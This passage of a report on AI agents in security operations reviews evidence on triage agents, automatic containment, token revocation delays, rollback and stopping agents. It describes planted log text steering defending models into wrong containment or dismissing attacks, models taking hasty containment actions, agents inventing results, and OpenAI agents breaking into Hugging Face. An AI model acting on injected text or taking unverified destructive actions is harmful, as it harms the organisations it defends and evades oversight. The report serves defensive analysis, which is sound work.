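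The evidence is better on AI that helps analysts without acting for them. In a randomised trial with 167 professional analysts, Microsoft tested its own agent for sorting suspicious emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes they read only the emails the agent flagged, and comes from a sample on which the agent made no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure fell to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from keeping harmless emails out of the analysts' queue.

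Bono also tested what happens when the agent is wrong, by switching its verdict and explanation on some emails. Analysts who saw the agent call a malicious email harmless missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that analysts add little by rereading emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent might as well close them itself.

This saves time, but it removes the only second check. In Bono's less accurate case, the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, so it would close the other 20% without anyone looking at them. Analysts working alone caught 79%, so the agent may still be worth using at a company with thousands of reported emails.

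Evidence from daily work is smaller in scale. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's security team, where the researchers built an agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The agent could look things up but couldn't change anything. The researchers studied 108 real tickets from its last months of use and estimate that it saved its three most frequent users 30% to 50% of their time.

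That estimate is rough, because it compares measured times with the analysts' guesses about how long tickets used to take. One analyst's median was 7.6 minutes with the agent, against a guess of 15 without it. Another's was 20.6 minutes, no faster than their guess for a complex ticket and much slower than their 8-minute guess for a routine one. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent.

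The study is more useful as evidence about automatic containment. Analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets. The agent had called 70 of the 108 alerts uncertain or malicious, so analysts rejected its recommendation on nearly half of the alerts that might have led to action. They never added a stronger action than the agent had proposed.

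Many of these disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. Fifteen alerts that the agent rated uncertain involved the same kind of private network tunnel, which the analysts knew students often set up for ordinary reasons. An agent with permission to disconnect machines might have cut off many students. Nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts, so some may have been wrong.

### When the defence causes the damage

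False alarms do much more harm once software acts on them. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon investigation agent on 794 staged cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but also flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases. The paper's results by attack type add up to 100 harmless cases flagged, so the true figure may be a little higher.

About 60% of these staged cases were attacks. In a company where only 2% of alerts are real, 1,000 alerts would include 20 attacks. An agent with the same error rates would catch about 19 of them and also flag about 261 harmless alerts. If it disabled an account for every alert it flagged, about 93% of the lockouts would be for harmless alerts. With the invented costs in the earlier table, a 7% chance of a real attack justifies pausing an agent but not disabling an employee's account.

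Human analysts make many of the same mistakes. Begimher and colleagues report that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. These figures come from operational data, not the same test, so the comparison is only approximate. However, an analyst who is unsure can phone the employee before disabling the account.

Some models have also taken containment actions too readily. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four leading models of early 2026 on 40 simulated intrusions each. The models could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset users' accounts. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained model, also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of the incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came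 after the model had looked at trusted evidence about the target.

Newer models have replaced all four and may be more careful. Barnes's instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which might have encouraged the models to use them. But restraint can leave threats uncontained, and Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 37.5% of the incidents.

A defending agent is also an attractive target. To contain threats, it needs the power to disable accounts and isolate machines, and to investigate them, it has to read logs and emails that attackers may have written. It therefore has all three properties that an unsupervised agent shouldn't combine under Meta's Rule of Two. An attacker who can't break into a company's main server might still be able to plant text that makes the agent switch it off. In Barnes's simulation, planted text written to fit the business context affected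 the models' actions in 15% to 25% of incidents.

Attackers can also do the opposite and trick the defending agent into treating an attack as harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested a language model in a simulation of a large company's systems. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more when attackers wrote false explanations for their activity into log fields they controlled.

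Fixed limits on the model's authority helped a lot. In a later version, a rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was highly confident. It then dismissed none of the 25 attacks it judged in three simulated worlds, but it dismissed four attacks in three new simulated worlds. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of types that the designers hadn't tuned it for, so its good results may not last once attackers change their methods.

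Automatic containment can also cause an outage when the alarm is correct, because the intruder may be on a machine that every other machine depends on. Vallabhaneni and colleagues give the example of quarantining the only active DNS server, which computers use to find each other by name. They propose trying each containment on a simulated copy of the network first, and they require a script for undoing every action. They raise the outage as a design concern and don't report one that happened, so their work doesn't show how common such outages are.

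On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations using agents in cyber defence to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and add autonomy as their confidence grows. It expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but says people should approve high-impact actions and organisations should be able to review and reverse what agents do and halt them.

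A security team following this advice might start with an agent like the university's, which can only look things up. It could then allow short, reversible pauses of a single agent. The advice is harder to follow when a high-impact containment must happen within seconds, because no person can approve it in time. A company in that position would do better to limit the possible damage beforehand, for instance with a daily cap on changes to supplier accounts.

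### Extending or replacing existing controls

Valente and Zalewski write that the application boundary, the idea that trust applies to a whole application, is "reaching its end of life". AWS calls agents the most significant shift in security posture since the move to the cloud, but says securing them builds on familiar principles such as least privilege, defence in depth, and backup and recovery. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to manage agents within existing security frameworks and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

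These positions differ less than they seem to, since all three support checking each request separately. Valente and Zalewski present their design as an extension of BeyondCorp, and it keeps fixed rules and identity checks. They mainly want each permission to cover a single action on a single piece of data, which is a finer-grained form of least privilege.

The incidents support that change. PocketOS's token could delete storage although it only needed to manage web domains, and Drift's tokens let thieves export the text of every support case. Finer permissions would have limited the damage in both cases, without an AI model having to reason about anyone's intentions. These cases favour AWS's view that old principles still work if companies apply them more strictly. They don't show that strict rules are enough for harder cases, such as a forged supplier email that leads an agent to take only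 permitted steps.

The sides disagree about who should decide unclear cases. Valente and Zalewski would leave nearly all containment decisions to software. The agencies say that system designers or operators must determine in advance which actions need human approval, and that no agent should take a high-impact action without it. AWS takes a position between these two. The tests by Barnes and by Begimher and colleagues give good reason to doubt that software can contain threats without frequent mistakes. But people aren't a dependable alternative, since only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. These results favour keeping people for a few serious decisions and letting software take only the containment steps that a company can easily undo.

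They also disagree about how much work to give agents. Google and AWS assume that agents will handle important business across a company, and both sell services for running them. The agencies lose no sales if organisations wait, but they also don't miss out on the work that agents could have done. The university study partly supports the agencies, because its agent seems to have saved time even though it couldn't change anything.

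However, the agencies' own guidance also covers riskier tasks. It recommends that several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve a high-stakes one. This advice would be unnecessary if every organisation limited its agents to low-risk work. The agencies also base their caution on the current state of security practices and standards, so their disagreement with Google and AWS may be largely about timing.

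## Stopping an agent and undoing its work

An agent's work can continue after an analyst stops the agent. Suppose she cancels the supplier agent's task at ten o'clock, revokes its token and sees that its program has closed. By then the agent has already asked a sub-agent to check 200 more suppliers, queued a batch of account changes, scheduled one payment for noon and sent another to the bank. All of these can go ahead without the original program.

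Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of her three steps is enough. Cancelling is often only a request. In MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, a confirmation means the other side has accepted the request or tried to carry it out, so the work may continue. Closing the program doesn't affect work it has already handed to other machines. Revoking the token doesn't cancel other tokens the agent obtained with it, or stop a job that another system has already accepted. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that an agent can lose access to a document but keep a stored copy of what it read.

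Zhu and Wang's method for stopping all the work starts with the approval that allowed it. The company first blocks new permissions under that approval, and each system then refuses any further action that depends on it. The company also has to account for messages in transit, because the sender may report that it has nothing left to send just before the receiver reports that it has received nothing.

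In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through in three runs where the receiving system had no instruction to refuse it. The system refused the action in both runs where it had that instruction. The tests were small and used no real outside services. If an outside service offers no way to check or block pending work, their method reports the result as "indeterminate", which is more accurate than a dashboard that shows the agent as stopped.

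### Tokens that outlive their revocation

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves and never check with the issuer that it is still valid. When an administrator disables an account, its existing tokens can therefore keep working. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the security company ERNW's blog, puts this delay at up to 90 minutes for Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

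Microsoft's alternative is Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), in which Entra ID notifies a service of events such as an administrator disabling an account or resetting a password. The service can then reject a token before it expires. Microsoft aims for near-immediate enforcement but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

CAE builds on an open standard. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which lets systems send each other security events, and of a companion profile that defines events such as the end of a session. The profile's text covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. But a message that a session has ended only helps if the receiving service supports the standard and acts on the message.

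Few of Microsoft's own services seem to support CAE. ERNW examined tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found CAE support in 33 of them, or 4.5%. It found no sign of support in Azure Storage or in Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and encryption keys. Even where a service supports CAE, a program can request an ordinary token instead.

Google has had a similar problem with API keys, which give software access to its services. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials. In each, Leon deleted a key and kept sending requests with it until it stopped working. The table combines his results with ERNW's.

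| Credential | How long it worked after revocation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft token without CAE | up to 90 minutes |
| CAE token, SharePoint or Teams | usually 10 to 40 seconds |
| CAE token, Exchange Online | up to 5 minutes |
| Google API key | about 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer Gemini API key | about 1 minute |
| Google service account key | about 5 seconds |

ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so its times are rough. Google declined to fix the delay Leon found, then reopened his report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so its keys may now stop working sooner.

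Giving an agent its own identity makes its actions easier to trace, but in Microsoft's systems it can also make the agent harder to cut off. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, continuous access evaluation (CAE) for software identities covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, and developers have to opt in. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an application as compromised and cuts off its access, but only if the application's tokens support CAE. An agent using a clerk's login has wider CAE coverage, but disabling that login also locks out the clerk.

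### Four systems out of five

Suppose the supplier agent has one token for five systems: the mailbox, the contract store, the payment system, the customer database and a file store. It starts taking ten harmful actions a minute, two in each system. After five minutes and 50 harmful actions, an analyst revokes the token. Four systems reject it immediately, but the file store keeps accepting it for another hour.

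The agent continues in the file store at two actions a minute and takes another 120 actions, more than twice as many as before. If it moves all its activity there, it takes another 600 instead of 120. The time to containment is 65 minutes in either case, although the average delay across the five systems is only 12 minutes.

If the agent runs on the company's own machines, closing its program stops its calls even while the token is valid, but it doesn't stop a sub-agent or a thief with a copy of the token. The analyst could also block the account directly in the file store, if she knows that this is the system that is slow to revoke access. A list of each system's revocation delay, made beforehand, would let her start there.

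She should also start with any system that can issue new credentials. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new keys.

### What can be undone

Once the agent has stopped, the company has to deal with what the agent did. An action is *reversible* if the company can restore the earlier state, for example by recovering a deleted file from a good backup. A *compensable* action has lasting effects, but a second action can make up for them, as when a shop refunds a payment. The refund may arrive days later, and the bank may keep a fee. An *irreversible* action has no adequate remedy. For example, a stranger who has read a leaked document will still know what it said even if they delete it at the company's request.

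*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The airline will refund the flight, the hotel charges a fee for cancelling, and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. It therefore makes sense to send the email last.

An action can also become harder to undo as other people use its result. Restoring a price list is simple if nobody has read the wrong version, but once customers have ordered at the wrong prices, the company also has to honour or cancel their orders.

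### Sagas and their limits

A single database can undo a group of changes fairly easily. It treats them as one transaction, keeps enough information to restore the old values, and usually hides the changes from other users until all of them have succeeded. If one fails, the database cancels them all. A mailbox, a payment system and a bank have no such shared record, and the bank won't delay a payment until the mailbox is ready to complete its own change.

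In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as a way to handle long jobs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how a saga splits a large transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating step that undoes its effects. If steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ succeed and *T*₄ fails, the system runs the compensating steps *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁, in that order.

For example, the supplier agent changes an account number, pays an invoice and emails the supplier to confirm the payment. To undo this, the company sends a correction, asks for the money back and restores the old account number.

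Each of these steps can fail. The supplier may have shipped goods because of the first email before the correction arrives. The bank may be unable to recover the money. Restoring the old account number can also do new damage. If a clerk phoned the supplier on Tuesday and entered the right number, automatically undoing the agent's change from Monday would erase her correction. The undo should therefore first check that the record still holds the value the agent wrote.

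Sagas are harder to use with agents than with scripts. A programmer can write a compensating step for each step of a script, but an agent chooses its steps while it works. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, uses a language model to find the compensating steps, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* points out that the model may make them up. STRATUS, another system, keeps a list of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse, according to *POLAR* (2026). *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. That seems safer than asking a model to plan its own clean-up after it has made a mistake or an attacker has hijacked it.

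### How well agents recover in tests

Researchers have written far more about undo mechanisms than about how well those mechanisms work. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works and reported that researchers almost never measured it as a capability.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix, their system that lets an agent make reversible changes immediately but holds back emails and other irreversible actions until the rest of the job has succeeded. In simulated customer service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, agents with Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving errors behind. With most alternatives, including a saga, agents finished between 0% and 7%. With one that replayed the work from a saved checkpoint, they finished 53%, a negligible difference from Atomix on 30 tasks.

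Atomix did much better with emails that should never have gone out. Of 500 such emails, the saga let 400 through, the checkpoint method 200 and Atomix none. Two other methods also let none through but needed more custom code. The protection depends on someone labelling each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled email as reversible, Atomix let 300 through.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a system makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the change happened, and if it tries again, it may, for example, charge a customer twice. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying caused duplicate actions in 53% of trials.

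Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse, recovering about 21% of the time with simple retries. The best remedy was to have every receiving system recognise and ignore repeated requests, which raised the models' recovery rate to 97%. The tests covered only 12 workflows in simulated systems, but they suggest that a company should fix its payment system before looking for a more careful agent.

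### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a job can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 supplier records from an old payment system to a new one, and deletes each old record after copying it. If an analyst stops it after 500, neither system has a complete list, and the next payment run may miss half the suppliers.

Sah and colleagues' results support this worry. They interrupted four workflows at different points and tested four ways of recovering.

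| Recovery method | Interrupted before the change | During the change | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a label to identify repeats | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Agent's own record of its actions | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the system, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The 26% comes entirely from one workflow. In the other three, checking first didn't help. One agent, for instance, couldn't continue because the interrupted operation had left a lock file behind.

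These faults were sudden, but an analyst can often choose when to stop an agent. In the supplier example, she could let the agent finish its current record before stopping it. The list would still be split between two systems, but no single record would be damaged, and she could pause the payment run until someone finishes moving the list.

Letting an agent finish its work before stopping it makes sense only if the remaining steps are sound. If the agent is writing a thief's account number into each record, finishing the job adds to the damage. A company could therefore have two kinds of stop, one that waits for the current step to finish and one that cuts the agent off immediately. The first needs a short time limit that the agent can't change, since a hijacked agent might never finish its step.

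### When agents accept each other's errors

Stopping one agent may not be enough if others have already used its output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners extend their scenario of overloaded agents to show this. Separate agents plan a task, retrieve information and carry out the work. When some parts fail under the load, agents invent results, which later agents accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends back harmful instructions and compromises another agent. Because the agents trust each other, the false information spreads and sensitive data is exposed.

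If an analyst stops only the agent that carries out the work, the planning agent still has the false information and will pass it to any replacement. She also has to find and clear what the other agents stored.

Checking between agents limits how errors build up along a chain. If each agent introduces an error 2% of the time and accepts everything it receives, the final result is wrong about 6% of the time with three agents and 18% with ten. If each agent instead catches half the errors it receives, the error rate is about 3.5% with three agents and never rises above 4%, however long the chain.

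The agencies' scenario is invented, and real cascades are harder to measure. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists cascading failures among the systemic risks of agents. Mohammadi and colleagues measured a much simpler problem, in which one agent acts on information that another has just made out of date. They gave agents conflicting jobs on the same order, such as cancelling it and changing its delivery address. Without coordination, four agents caused 3 conflicts per run and eight caused 7. Atomix prevented all of them. No agent had to rely on a result that another had invented, so the experiment doesn't show how far false information would spread.

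Among the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in, later agents used signing material that earlier ones had left behind, which is some evidence of spread. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

The agencies also suggest using redundant agents to check each other's output. This works best if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents must all approve a payment, and each approves 5% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve about one bad payment in 8,000, compared with one in 20 if they always make the same mistakes.

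Copies of one model have the same training and often the same instructions, so a forged letter from a supplier that convinces one will probably convince the others. Randomness in their answers adds some variety, but it doesn't remove a weakness they all share. Using different models should help, though many of the attacks in one prompt injection competition worked on several models. A phone call to the supplier is a more independent check than another agent.

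Stopping an agent that several others rely on can disrupt all of them. *VERA* (2026) observes that existing methods cancel an agent's credentials, not its permission to work for one particular agent. If a scheduling agent and a billing agent share an assistant, and an attacker compromises the scheduling agent, the company should be able to stop the assistant's work for scheduling without interrupting billing. *VERA* proposes a way to do this, but a company without one may have to stop the assistant's work for both.

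### Preparing to stop and recover

Backups need to be stored where no agent's credentials can reach them, since PocketOS lost the backups it kept on the same volume as its database. They may also need to be more frequent. If a company backs up its supplier records once an hour, restoring them might erase four changes by a clerk but 300 by an agent that makes five a minute. Someone will then have to re-enter the changes that were correct.

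Logs can reduce that work, because they show which changes to undo and which to keep. They have to record both the old and new values, and agents must not be able to edit them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend that agents delegate work only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. An analyst could use that record to find every sub-agent she needs to stop. The agencies advise using credentials that expire when a job is complete, so that fewer are left to revoke.

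The agencies tell organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering from it. A useful test would include activity that can continue after the agent stops, which a simple demonstration misses. An organisation could give a harmless test agent a sub-agent, a queued job and a task scheduled for an hour later, then order it to stop. Staff would watch every system for at least the lifetime of its longest-lived token. Leon similarly advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a process that takes 30 minutes and watching for unexpected use during that time.

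Finally, the company needs a way to work without the agent. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent, so that operators can return to one that behaved well, and designing systems to keep some functions running when others fail. If every version has the same flaw, neither measure helps and people have to do the work.

When a company stops an agent, its staff may not be able to do all of the agent's work by hand. If an agent processes 2,000 invoices a day and a clerk needs 20 minutes for each, replacing the agent would take about 83 clerks working eight-hour days. A company with five clerks could handle only 120 invoices a day. It should decide beforehand which payments can't wait, and have the clerks process a few invoices by hand every month so that they remember how.
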